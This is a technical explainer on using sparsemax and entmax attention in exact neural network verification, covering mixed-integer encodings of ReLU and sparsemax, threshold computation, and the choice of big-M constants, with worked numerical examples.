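# Sparsemax and entmax attention in exact neural network verification

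## Attention weights and the problem softmax poses for exact verification

Sparsemax and entmax can replace softmax in the attention layers of a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Like softmax, they turn a list of numbers into non-negative weights that sum to one, but they can also give a weight of exactly zero. Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a network behaves as specified on every input in some region. Its exact methods handle linear functions well and curved ones badly, which is why sparsemax and entmax are of interest. Softmax is curved, while sparsemax consists of finitely many linear pieces. The entmax family contains both, and its other members are curved too.

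### One attention head

A transformer represents each token (a word, a fragment of a word, a patch of an image) as a vector, and an attention head lets each token draw information from the others. Three learned matrices turn the vector of token i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head then compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens. The result for token j is its score, the scaled inner product

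zⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d,

where q is the query in question and d is the length of the query and key vectors. A normalization function turns the row of scores z₁, …, zₙ into weights p₁, …, pₙ, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ. The weights form a point of the probability simplex, the set of all vectors with non-negative entries that sum to one. The usual normalization is softmax:

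pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With scalar values of 10, 0 and −10, the head outputs about 5.75. Lowering the last score from 0 to −5 shrinks its weight to about 0.0007, which is still positive, and the other two weights rise to make up the difference. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, and changing any one score changes all the weights.

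### A robustness property on a small classifier

The property that verifiers most commonly try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the predicted class. Suppose a classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. It is locally robust at an input x of class c if, for every x′ whose coordinates each lie within ε of those of x, output c at x′ is larger than every other output. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also formalize fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision) and the equivalence of two networks on a given set of inputs.

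A classifier small enough to check by hand will serve for the rest of this section. It takes one number x and has two outputs:

f_A(x) = 0.6
f_B(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

The function max(0, t) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. At x = 0 the outputs are 0.6 and 0, so the classifier picks class A. With ε = 1, the classifier is robust if it picks A for every x between −1 and 1. It does, because f_B is zero for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 1. A real network has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so nobody can draw its graph, and testing sample points leaves the points between them unchecked.

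Verifiers search for a violation, here an x in the region with f_B(x) ≥ f_A(x). A complete (or exact) verifier, given enough time, either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists. An incomplete verifier computes a set that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. The simplest kind bounds each part of the network separately. In the example, max(0, x) lies between 0 and 1 and max(0, x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so f_B cannot exceed 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove robustness, since f_A is 0.6. It is loose because it combines the largest value of one ReLU with the smallest value of the other, although no single x produces both. If f_A were 1.2, the same bound would prove robustness. An incomplete verifier's proofs are sound, but when it fails to find one, the network may or may not be robust.

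Complete methods can therefore measure robustness as well as certify it. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on the rest. A complete verifier also leaves some cases unresolved under a time limit, but a longer limit resolves more of them.

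### How a solver represents a ReLU exactly

Tjeng and colleagues wrote the search for a counterexample as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints over continuous variables and whole-number variables. Commercial and academic solvers for such programs have existed for decades. Most of a network fits the format at once, because multiplying by fixed weights and adding is already linear. The ReLU needs a trick. Let y = max(0, t), and suppose that t is known to lie between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Then four linear constraints and one variable a that is either 0 or 1 capture the function:

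y ≥ t
y ≥ 0
y ≤ t − l·(1 − a)
y ≤ u·a

When a = 1, the constraints y ≥ t and y ≤ t force y = t, and y ≤ u holds automatically. When a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y = 0, and y ≤ t − l holds automatically because t − l is never negative. In the example, t = x ranges from −1 to 1. At t = 0.5, setting a = 0 would require 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0, which is impossible, so a = 1 and y = 0.5. At t = −0.4, setting a = 1 would require 0 ≤ y ≤ −0.4, which is also impossible, so a = 0 and y = 0. These are called big-M constraints because the constants −l and u are large enough to make a constraint redundant whenever a switches it off.

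Solvers handle the zero-one variables by branch-and-bound. They first let each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that is easy to solve but allows values the network cannot produce. In the example, this relaxed program gives f_B a maximum of 0.75 at x = 0.5, where a = 0.75 and the ReLU max(0, x) takes the impossible value 0.75. Since 0.75 exceeds 0.6, the solver cannot conclude anything and splits the problem in two. Setting a = 0 forces x ≤ 0, so f_B is at most 0. Setting a = 1 forces max(0, x) = x, so f_B is at most 0.5. Both maxima are below 0.6, so the proof is complete after one split. If f_A were 0.4 instead, the a = 1 branch would return x = 0.5, and running the network on that input would confirm that class B wins.

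In the worst case, the number of branches can double with every ReLU. Verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in general. In practice, the growth depends partly on how many switches the solver needs. If the bounds show that t never changes sign over the region, the ReLU is either constantly zero or equal to t, and it needs no switch. Such stable units let Tjeng and colleagues verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only the slightly altered ones, the mean time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

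A looser relaxation also means more branching. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of the ReLU max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxed big-M constraints allow 0.25. The encoding is exact once every switch is 0 or 1, but it can be loose before then.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution, is an alternative to MILP. It can represent the ReLU directly as two cases: either t ≤ 0 and y = 0, or t > 0 and y = t. If the constraints for the network, the region and the violated property have no solution together, the property is proved for that region. Any solution is a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues found that their MILP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude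 faster than Reluplex, then the leading SMT-based tool, at finding the smallest change to an image of a digit that flips its predicted class.

The ReLU encoding extends to any piecewise-linear function, because such a function has finitely many pieces and satisfies a linear equation on each, over a region described by linear inequalities. A solver can use one zero-one variable per piece, require that exactly one of them equal 1, and use big-M constraints to switch off the equations and inequalities of all the other pieces. Tjeng and colleagues encode the maximum y of several numbers this way. Each candidate xᵢ gets a zero-one variable aᵢ, the aᵢ sum to one, y is at least every candidate, and y is at most xᵢ wherever aᵢ = 1. Bounds again shrink the encoding, because a candidate whose upper bound lies below another candidate's lower bound can't be the maximum and can be dropped.

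### Why softmax does not fit

Softmax on the two scores t and 0 gives the first token the weight exp(t) / (exp(t) + 1), which is the sigmoid function of t. No MILP can represent this function exactly. Once every zero-one variable is fixed, the remaining constraints describe a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The sigmoid's graph contains no line segment, so each assignment of the zero-one variables can capture at most one point of it, and finitely many assignments cannot cover the whole curve.

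A solver can approximate the sigmoid with straight lines. A single line from its value at t = 0 to its value at t = 2 gives 0.690 at t = 1, where the true weight is 0.731. Breaking the line at t = 1 cuts the largest error from about 0.04 to about 0.012 but requires an extra switch. Further breaks shrink the error but never remove it, and each adds another switch.

If straight lines replace the curve, the verifier analyzes a slightly different network, and neither its proofs nor its counterexamples need hold for the real one. Verifiers therefore normally surround the curve with a band that certainly contains it. Proofs then also hold for the real network, but a failed proof no longer implies that a counterexample exists, because the violation may use a point of the band that lies off the curve. If running the real network on the suspicious input changes the class, the counterexample is real.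 If the class stays the same, the network may be robust or the band may be too wide, and the failed proof does not show which.

Incomplete verifiers often fail to certify inputs that are robust. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) compared two such verifiers on small attention models that tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart. With 16 tokens per image and pixel changes of up to 0.03, CROWN, a standard verifier, certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images. The paper's own verifier, which computes the exact worst case of the softmax step given a range for each score, certified 77.8%. More than half of the correctly classified images were therefore robust, but CROWN's bounds were too loose to prove it. The newer verifier is still incomplete because it treats the scores as if they could vary independently, when they all depend on the same input.

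Branch-and-bound can narrow the band by splitting the region into ever smaller parts, which in principle settles any property that holds or fails by a clear margin. A ReLU becomes exactly linear once its switch is set, but softmax remains curved on every part, however small, so the splitting has no natural end. In one setting that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested, a branch-and-bound verifier with ten minutes per instance certified 50.0% of cases, while their method certified 62.5% and needed less than a tenth of a second. They conclude that exact methods do not scale to softmax attention in which every token keeps some weight.

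An algorithm can always settle an exact verification question about a ReLU network, because the problem translates into linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that, for a set of activation functions that includes the sigmoid, such an algorithm exists if and only if one can decide every statement about real numbers that involves the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether this is possible. It is if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true, a result for which Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) gave a new proof in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, but the conjecture was still open in November 2026. The theorem of Isac and colleagues does not cover softmax itself, though the two-score case above shows that softmax contains the sigmoid.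 The theorem has limited practical importance, because allowing a small error makes the related problem of computing a network's output range NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

Softmax causes difficulty inside attention because later layers use the weights themselves. Many classifiers also apply softmax to their final outputs, but there it is harmless because it preserves the order of the outputs and so never changes the predicted class. Attention also multiplies quantities that both vary with the input, queries with keys and weights with values, and an MILP cannot express these products.

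### Changing the model instead of the verifier

In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that every earlier transformer verifier they reviewed approximated softmax. They instead changed the network, training transformers with sparsemax, which returns the point of the probability simplex closest to the scores. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so zero-one variables can represent it exactly. Attention still multiplies variables together, so they stated the whole problem as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), an MILP that also allows products of two variables. They called this an interim solution. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, went further, replacing softmax with sparsemax and the usual curved activation function with a piecewise-linear one, and removing layer normalization, a rescaling step that involves square roots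 and division.

A proof about a sparsemax transformer holds only for that transformer, not for a softmax model trained for the same task. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the sparsemax model.

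## Sparsemax as a projection onto the probability simplex

A row of n scores is a point in n-dimensional space, and the probability simplex is a region of the same space. With three tokens the simplex is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every possible triple of attention weights is a point of that triangle. The scores usually lie off it, since they can be negative and need not sum to one. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, defined sparsemax as the function that takes the scores to the nearest point of the simplex in ordinary Euclidean distance:

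sparsemax(z) = the point p of the simplex that minimizes (p₁ − z₁)² + … + (pₙ − zₙ)²

Mathematicians call this operation a projection. It has exactly one result, because if two points of the simplex tied for nearest, the point halfway between them would also be in the simplex and would be nearer.

The scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) sum to 2.2, but attention weights must sum to one. Subtracting 0.4 from each score brings the sum down to one but gives (0.8, 0.5, −0.3), and a weight can't be negative. Raising the negative entry to zero brings the sum back up to 1.3. Subtracting 0.55 from each score instead, and then raising the negative entry to zero, gives (0.65, 0.35, 0), which sums to one and is the sparsemax of the scores. Its squared distance from the scores is 0.615, compared with about 0.81 for the softmax weights, which are about (0.48, 0.36, 0.16). Softmax weights always lie in the interior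 of the triangle of possible weights, whereas sparsemax weights can lie on an edge, as they do here, or at a corner.

### Where the threshold comes from

The example used a simple recipe: subtract the same number from every score, then replace negative results with zero. The optimality conditions of the minimization show that this recipe gives the nearest point for any scores. Minimizing half the squared distance gives the same point and tidier derivatives. Attach a multiplier τ to the requirement that the weights sum to one, and a multiplier μᵢ to each requirement that pᵢ not be negative. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a minimum under constraints, are then:

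pᵢ − zᵢ + τ − μᵢ = 0 for every token i
pᵢ ≥ 0, μᵢ ≥ 0 and μᵢ·pᵢ = 0 for every token i
p₁ + … + pₙ = 1

If token i has positive weight, μᵢ must be zero, so pᵢ = zᵢ − τ, and the score must exceed τ. If token i has zero weight, the top line gives μᵢ = τ − zᵢ. This can't be negative, so the score is at most τ. One formula covers both cases:

pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so any point that meets the conditions is the minimum. In the example with τ = 0.55, the multipliers of the two tokens with positive weight are zero, and μ₃ = 0.45 is the rate at which half the squared distance would grow if the third token took weight from the others. In *Projection onto the probability simplex*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013) illustrate the formula by marking the scores as points on a line and shifting them all by the same amount until the positive values sum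 to one.

Only one value of τ can do this. Let g(t) be the sum of max(0, zᵢ − t) over all tokens. When t is at or above the largest score, g(t) is zero. As t decreases from there, g(t) grows continuously and without limit, so it equals 1 at exactly one point. In the example, g(0.9) = 0.3 and g(0.1) = 1.9, so τ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Two scores exceed t in that range, so g(t) = 0.3 + 2(0.9 − t), which equals 1 at t = 0.55.

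The same function also bounds τ. With the threshold set 1 below the largest score, the top token alone contributes 1, so τ is at least the largest score minus 1. With the threshold set 1/n below the largest score, no token contributes more than 1/n, so τ is at most the largest score minus 1/n. In the example, this interval runs from 0.2 to about 0.87. In *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) approach τ by repeatedly halving the interval.

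Because of the lower limit, any token whose score is at least 1 below the top score gets zero weight, whatever the other scores are. If the top score leads the runner-up by 1 or more, all the weight goes to the top-scoring token, and the head's output is that token's value vector. Martins and Astudillo prove that a single token gets all the weight only in this case.

### Computing the threshold

If the support S were known, τ would follow at once. The weights in S sum to one, so the scores in S, each reduced by τ, must sum to one, and therefore

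τ = (sum of the scores in S − 1) / |S|,

where |S| is the number of tokens in S. The support always consists of the highest-scoring tokens, so there are only n candidates to try. The sorting algorithm that Martins and Astudillo give tries them in order:

1. Sort the scores from largest to smallest.
2. For k = 1, 2, …, n, add up the k largest scores, subtract 1 and divide by k. The result is the threshold that would apply if the support had k tokens.
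3. Find the largest k for which the k-th largest score exceeds its own candidate threshold. That k is the size of the support, and its candidate is τ.
4. Give every token the weight max(0, zᵢ − τ).

| k | k-th largest score | Sum of the k largest | Candidate threshold | Does the score exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.55 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | no |

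In the example, the support has two tokens and τ = 0.55. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang prove from the optimality conditions that the answers are always a run of yes followed by a run of no, so the search can stop at the first no. Let m be the true size of the support, with the tokens numbered in sorted order, and let Pₖ be k times the margin by which the k-th score exceeds its candidate threshold. For k up to m, Pₖ equals k(zₖ − τ) plus the sum of zⱼ − τ over tokens k + 1 to m, and all of these terms are positive. For k beyond m, Pₖ equals m(zₖ − τ) plus the sum of zₖ − zⱼ over tokens m + 1 to k, and none of these terms is positive.

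Sorting isn't necessary to find τ. For any non-empty set of tokens, the formula above gives a value that we call the set's threshold. The positive differences zᵢ − τ over the whole row sum to exactly 1, so the differences over any set sum to at most 1, and the set's threshold is therefore at most τ. The support's threshold is τ itself, so τ is the largest threshold over all non-empty sets. In the example, the thresholds are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.9 for single tokens, 0.55, 0.15 and 0 for pairs, and 0.4 for all three tokens, so τ = 0.55.

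Michelot's 1986 method relies on this fact. It first assumes that every token is in the support, which gives an estimate of 0.4 for τ in the example. The third score is below 0.4, and therefore below τ, so the method permanently discards that token. The remaining two tokens give an estimate of 0.55, and the method stops because both scores exceed it.

The sorting method is much older than sparsemax. Peters and colleagues credit it to Held, Wolfe and Crowder (1974), in *Validation of subgradient optimization*, and to Michelot. The projection is also a special case of the continuous quadratic knapsack problem, which divides a fixed budget among competing uses. Secchin and Silva (2026), in *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem*, describe Condat's 2016 algorithm as the most widely used for the simplex. It refines Michelot's idea by updating the threshold after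 each discarded token. Their own method finds the root of the piecewise-linear function g(t) − 1 by Newton steps, and it generally runs faster than Condat's code on a single processor. The choice of algorithm affects a model's speed but not proofs about the model, because every exact method computes the same weights. A verification solver needs only the conditions that τ and the weights satisfy.

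### One linear formula for each support

Once the support S is fixed, τ is a linear function of the scores plus a constant, and so is every weight:

pᵢ = zᵢ − (sum of the scores in S − 1) / |S| for tokens in S
pᵢ = 0 for all other tokens

The formula holds wherever every score in S exceeds the threshold of S and every other score is at or below it. These conditions are linear inequalities in the scores, so each support has its own region with flat boundaries. For the support {1, 2} in a row of three scores, they require that z₁ and z₂ differ by less than 1 and that z₃ is at most (z₁ + z₂ − 1)/2. The example meets both conditions, since z₁ and z₂ differ by 0.3 and z₃ is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.55.

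Every non-empty set of tokens is the support for some scores, because a point already in the simplex is its own nearest point. The scores (0.5, 0.5, 0), for instance, have support {1, 2}. A row of n scores therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 regions, one for each support. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (Farinhas, Aziz and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same number by matching each support with a face of the simplex. With three tokens, the faces are the triangle itself, its three edges and its three corners. With 16 tokens there are 65,535 regions, far too many for an encoding with one zero-one variable per linear piece. However, one such variable per token is enough to tell the supports apart.

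The linear pieces also join without jumps. Keep the scores 1.2 and 0.9, and let the third score t rise from 0.1:

| Third score t | Support | τ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.55 | 1, 2 | 0.55 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 |
| 0.55 to 1.6 | 1, 2, 3 | (1.1 + t)/3 | (2.5 − t)/3, (1.6 − t)/3, (2t − 1.1)/3 |
| 1.6 to 2.2 | 1, 3 | (0.2 + t)/2 | (2.2 − t)/2, 0, (t − 0.2)/2 |
| 2.2 and above | 3 | t − 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

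At t = 0.55 the formulas for two and for three tokens both give (0.65, 0.35, 0), and at t = 1.6 the formulas on either side both give (0.3, 0, 0.7). The formulas agree wherever the support changes, because a token enters or leaves the support when its score equals the threshold τ of the other tokens in it. Including that token adds τ to the sum of scores and one to the count, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and the token's own weight is zero at that point.

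With two tokens whose scores are t and 0, sparsemax gives the first token a weight of 0 for t below −1, (t + 1)/2 for t between −1 and 1, and 1 for t above 1. Martins and Astudillo call this the hard version of the sigmoid, which is the curve softmax gives for two tokens. Both functions equal 0.5 at t = 0, but sparsemax reaches 0 and 1, while the sigmoid only approaches them. The hard sigmoid is the difference of two ReLUs, max(0, (t + 1)/2) − max(0, (t − 1)/2), so the big-M constraints for a ReLU are enough to represent two-token sparsemax exactly.

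### How fast the weights change

The Jacobian of a normalization is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which weight i changes as score j changes. For sparsemax it follows directly from the linear formula. If tokens i and j are both in the support, the entry is 1 − 1/|S| when i = j and −1/|S| otherwise. All other entries are zero. In matrix form this is

diag(s) − s·sᵀ / |S|,

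where s is the column with a 1 for each token in the support and a 0 for every other token, and diag(s) is the square matrix with s on its diagonal. In the example, raising the first score by a small amount δ raises the first weight by 0.5δ, lowers the second by 0.5δ and leaves the third at zero. With softmax, the three weights change by about 0.25δ, −0.17δ and −0.08δ.

Peters and colleagues note that the sparsemax Jacobian depends only on the support, so it is the same for the weights (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). They consider this a drawback in training because the gradient carries less information. It is an advantage for a verifier because the support determines every slope exactly. On the boundary between two regions, the slopes on the two sides differ and the Jacobian does not exist. For training, Martins and Astudillo allow any matrix between the Jacobians of the adjoining regions.

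Sparsemax reacts more sharply than softmax when several tokens compete. Martins and Astudillo compare two tokens in one row. If token j scores at least as high as token i, then

0 ≤ pⱼ − pᵢ ≤ η·(zⱼ − zᵢ),

with η = 1 for sparsemax and η = 1/2 for softmax. For sparsemax, if both tokens are in the support, the difference in weight equals the difference in score. If only token j is, its weight zⱼ − τ is at most zⱼ − zᵢ, because zᵢ is at most τ. If neither is, the difference is zero. The top two scores in the example differ by 0.3. Their sparsemax weights also differ by 0.3, and their softmax weights by 0.125.

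A verifier also needs to bound how far the weights can move when the scores change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, list a constant of 1 for both sparsemax and softmax. This is larger than necessary for softmax. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that its exact constant is 1/2, whether changes are measured by Euclidean distance, by the largest change in any coordinate, or by any of the standard norms between them.

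Sparsemax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 in Euclidean distance. The constant is at most 1 because projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart. It is at least 1 because, when two tokens share the weight, raising one score by a small δ and lowering the other by δ changes the weights by the same amounts. When a verifier has only an interval for each score, the natural measure is the largest change in any coordinate. By that measure, the constant is 2(1 − 1/k) when k tokens share the weight, which is 1 for two tokens and approaches 2 for many. For example, changing three scores from (0, 0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) raises the first sparsemax weight from 1/3 by 0.133, but raises the first softmax weight by only 0.046. The same uncertainty about the scores can therefore leave a sparsemax weight much less certain than a softmax weight. Outside the support, sparsemax is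 less sensitive than softmax, because small changes in the scores leave a zero weight at exactly zero unless the score lies on the threshold.

### What sparsemax shares with softmax

Softmax and sparsemax share several properties. Reordering the scores reorders the weights in the same way, and equal scores get equal weights. A higher score never gets a lower weight, although sparsemax can give zero weight to several tokens with different scores.

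Adding the same constant to every score leaves the sparsemax output unchanged, because τ rises by the same constant. Laha and colleagues regard this as a possible weakness. Sparsemax gives (0, 1) for both the scores (0, 1) and the scores (100, 101), but they would prefer weights closer to (0.5, 0.5) for the second pair because its relative difference is tiny.

Multiplying the scores by a constant does change the weights under both functions. Doubling the example's scores to (2.4, 1.8, 0.2) changes the sparsemax weights from (0.65, 0.35, 0) to (0.8, 0.2, 0). Dividing the original scores by ten gives about (0.38, 0.35, 0.27), so the third token rejoins the support. As the multiplier grows, both functions concentrate the weight on the top-scoring token. Softmax never puts all the weight there, but sparsemax does once the gap between the top two scores reaches 1, which happens in this example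 at a multiplier of about 3.3. The number of zeros a sparsemax head produces therefore depends on the scale of the learned scores as well as their order.

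## Encoding sparsemax exactly for a solver

A solver searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints rather than running sparsemax step by step, so an exact encoding is a list that only the true weights satisfy. One encoding turns each step of the sorting algorithm into constraints. Another uses the closed form pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ), requires the weights to sum to one, and treats the threshold τ as an unknown. For a row of 10 tokens, the sorting encoding needs 110 zero-one variables and the threshold encoding needs 10.

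### Writing the sorting algorithm as constraints

Liao and colleagues encoded the sorting algorithm. To sort n scores, they use n² zero-one variables Rₖⱼ, where Rₖⱼ = 1 means that token j has the k-th largest score:

Rₖ₁ + … + Rₖₙ = 1 for every rank k
R₁ⱼ + … + Rₙⱼ = 1 for every token j
sₖ = Rₖ₁·z₁ + … + Rₖₙ·zₙ for every rank k
s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ

The top two lines match tokens to ranks one-to-one, so s₁, …, sₙ are the scores in some order. The last line makes that order descending.

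The support comes next. Let

ρₖ = 1 + k·sₖ − (s₁ + … + sₖ).

This is k times the margin by which the k-th largest score exceeds its candidate threshold, so ρₖ is positive exactly when the k-th token is in the support. Another n zero-one variables ζₖ record whether it is positive, through two big-M constraints for each rank:

ρₖ ≤ Mₖ⁺·ζₖ
−ρₖ + η ≤ Mₖ⁻·(1 − ζₖ)

Here η is a small positive constant such as 10⁻⁶. Setting ζₖ = 0 forces ρₖ ≤ 0, and setting ζₖ = 1 forces ρₖ ≥ η. The size of the support is then ζ₁ + … + ζₙ, and the threshold satisfies

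τ·(ζ₁ + … + ζₙ) = (sum of the scores in the support) − 1.

The encoding replaces the division in the formula for τ with a product of two variables, which makes the constraint quadratic. For the scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1), the margins ρ are 1, 0.7 and −0.9, so ζ = (1, 1, 0). The constraint is then 2τ = 2.1 − 1, which gives τ = 0.55.

Two lemmas set the constants. The difference ρₖ − ρₖ₊₁ equals k(sₖ − sₖ₊₁), which is never negative, and ρ₁ is always 1. No ρₖ can therefore exceed 1, and Mₖ⁺ = 1 works for every rank and every input. For the other constant, suppose that each score zᵢ is known to lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, and write max u for the largest upper bound in the row and min l for the smallest lower bound. Since ρₖ is 1 plus the k − 1 differences sₖ − sⱼ for the higher-ranked scores sⱼ, it is at least

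λₖ = 1 − (k − 1)(max u − min l).

Liao and colleagues set Mₖ⁻ = |λₖ| + η when λₖ is zero or negative. When λₖ is positive, ρₖ is always positive, so the first big-M constraint forces ζₖ = 1 and the second is unnecessary.

If each of the three example scores can move by up to 0.4, then z₁ lies in [0.8, 1.6], z₂ in [0.5, 1.3] and z₃ in [−0.3, 0.5], which gives λ₂ = −0.9 and λ₃ = −2.8. These constants can be tightened because the k-th largest score always lies between the k-th largest lower bound and the k-th largest upper bound. In the example, ρ₂ is therefore at least 0.5 − 1.6 + 1 = −0.1, and ρ₃ is at least −2.5.

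The quadratic constraint is not essential either. The support size is a sum of zero-one variables, so τ·(ζ₁ + … + ζₙ) is a sum of terms τ·ζₖ. Big-M constraints can represent the product of a zero-one variable and a bounded variable exactly. The same method removes the products Rₖⱼ·zⱼ from the sorting step. Liao and colleagues needed a solver for quadratic constraints anyway, because attention multiplies variables elsewhere.

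### Writing the closed form as constraints

The threshold encoding has one zero-one variable bᵢ for each token, which says whether the token is in the support. For each token i it requires

pᵢ ≥ 0
pᵢ ≥ zᵢ − τ
pᵢ ≤ bᵢ
pᵢ ≤ zᵢ − τ + Mᵢ·(1 − bᵢ)

and for the whole row it requires

p₁ + … + pₙ = 1.

The four constraints for a token are the big-M encoding of a ReLU applied to zᵢ − τ, with an upper bound of 1 on the output. No constraint computes τ, because requiring the outputs to sum to 1 fixes its value.

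Any solution of these constraints gives the sparsemax weights. As in the ReLU encoding, bᵢ = 1 forces pᵢ = zᵢ − τ and bᵢ = 0 forces pᵢ = 0. The top two constraints ensure that pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ) in both cases. Only one value of τ makes these weights sum to one, and that value is the sparsemax threshold.

Conversely, every row of scores within its bounds has a solution if the constants are large enough. The sparsemax weights and their threshold give one, with bᵢ = 1 for tokens in the support and bᵢ = 0 for the others. Tokens in the support meet all four constraints, because their weights equal zᵢ − τ and never exceed 1. For a token outside the support, only the fourth constraint could fail. It becomes 0 ≤ zᵢ − τ + Mᵢ, which holds if Mᵢ is at least τ − zᵢ.

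With the example scores fixed at (1.2, 0.9, 0.1), there are eight ways to set the three switches, and only one of them works:

| b₁, b₂, b₃ | τ required by the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | none | the weights sum to 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | fails: p₂ = 0 but z₂ − τ = 0.7 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.1 | fails: p₁ = 0 but z₁ − τ = 1.3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.9 | fails: p₁ = 0 but z₁ − τ = 2.1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 | weights (0.65, 0.35, 0) |
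| 1, 0, 1 | 0.15 | fails: p₃ would be −0.05 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | fails: p₁ = 0 but z₁ − τ = 1.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | fails: p₃ would be −0.3 |

The scores vary during verification, so different inputs need different switches, and the solver searches over all of them together.

### Choosing the constants

The threshold always lies between the top score minus 1 and the top score minus 1/n. Over a region, the top score is at least the largest lower bound, max l, and at most the largest upper bound, max u. Therefore

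max l − 1 ≤ τ ≤ max u − 1/n.

The largest possible value of τ − zᵢ is then at most max u − 1/n − lᵢ, so this value suffices for Mᵢ. In the example region, max u = 1.6 and τ is at most about 1.267. The constants are 0.467, 0.767 and 1.567, which a program should round up and never down. With two decimals, the full encoding is

p₁ ≥ 0, p₁ ≥ z₁ − τ, p₁ ≤ b₁, p₁ ≤ z₁ − τ + 0.47(1 − b₁)
p₂ ≥ 0, p₂ ≥ z₂ − τ, p₂ ≤ b₂, p₂ ≤ z₂ − τ + 0.77(1 − b₂)
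p₃ ≥ 0, p₃ ≥ z₃ − τ, p₃ ≤ b₃, p₃ ≤ z₃ − τ + 1.57(1 − b₃)
p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

together with the bounds on the scores and the requirement that each bᵢ be 0 or 1.

Running sparsemax twice gives a tighter range for τ. Raising a score never lowers τ, because it cannot decrease the sum of max(0, zᵢ − t) at any t. τ is therefore smallest when every score is at its lower bound and largest when every score is at its upper bound. The lower bounds (0.8, 0.5, −0.3) give τ = 0.15 and the upper bounds (1.6, 1.3, 0.5) give τ = 0.95, whereas the simple formula gave a range from −0.2 to 1.267. Subtracting each lower bound from 0.95 reduces the three constants to 0.15, 0.45 and 1.25.

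Setting Mᵢ too small is more dangerous than setting it too large. The proof that every solution gives the sparsemax weights never uses Mᵢ, so a bad constant can't produce false weights, but one that is too small can remove real inputs from the search. If M₃ were 0.3, the scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) would have no solution, because b₃ = 0 would require 0 ≤ 0.1 − 0.55 + 0.3 and b₃ = 1 would require a negative weight. The solver would miss a counterexample at those scores and might report a proof of a false property. The tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) warns that constants that are too small make the formulation invalid and that constants that are too large cause numerical trouble.

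Larger constants also loosen the relaxed problem, in which the switches can take fractional values. For the example scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1), the third token's true weight is zero, but the relaxation allows a weight of up to about 0.36 with M₃ = 1.57 and about 0.29 with M₃ = 1.25. With M₃ = 1,000, the limit rises to nearly 1, so the relaxation barely constrains the weight.

Using separate constants for the two upper limits on pᵢ also helps. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares two exact encodings of the ReLU. One uses separate lower and upper bounds, and the other uses whichever is larger in magnitude in both places, which makes it looser on one side. For sparsemax, the constant on the switch-on side is 1 for any scores, because no weight exceeds 1. A tighter bound on a particular weight can replace it.

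### Optimality conditions in earlier verifiers

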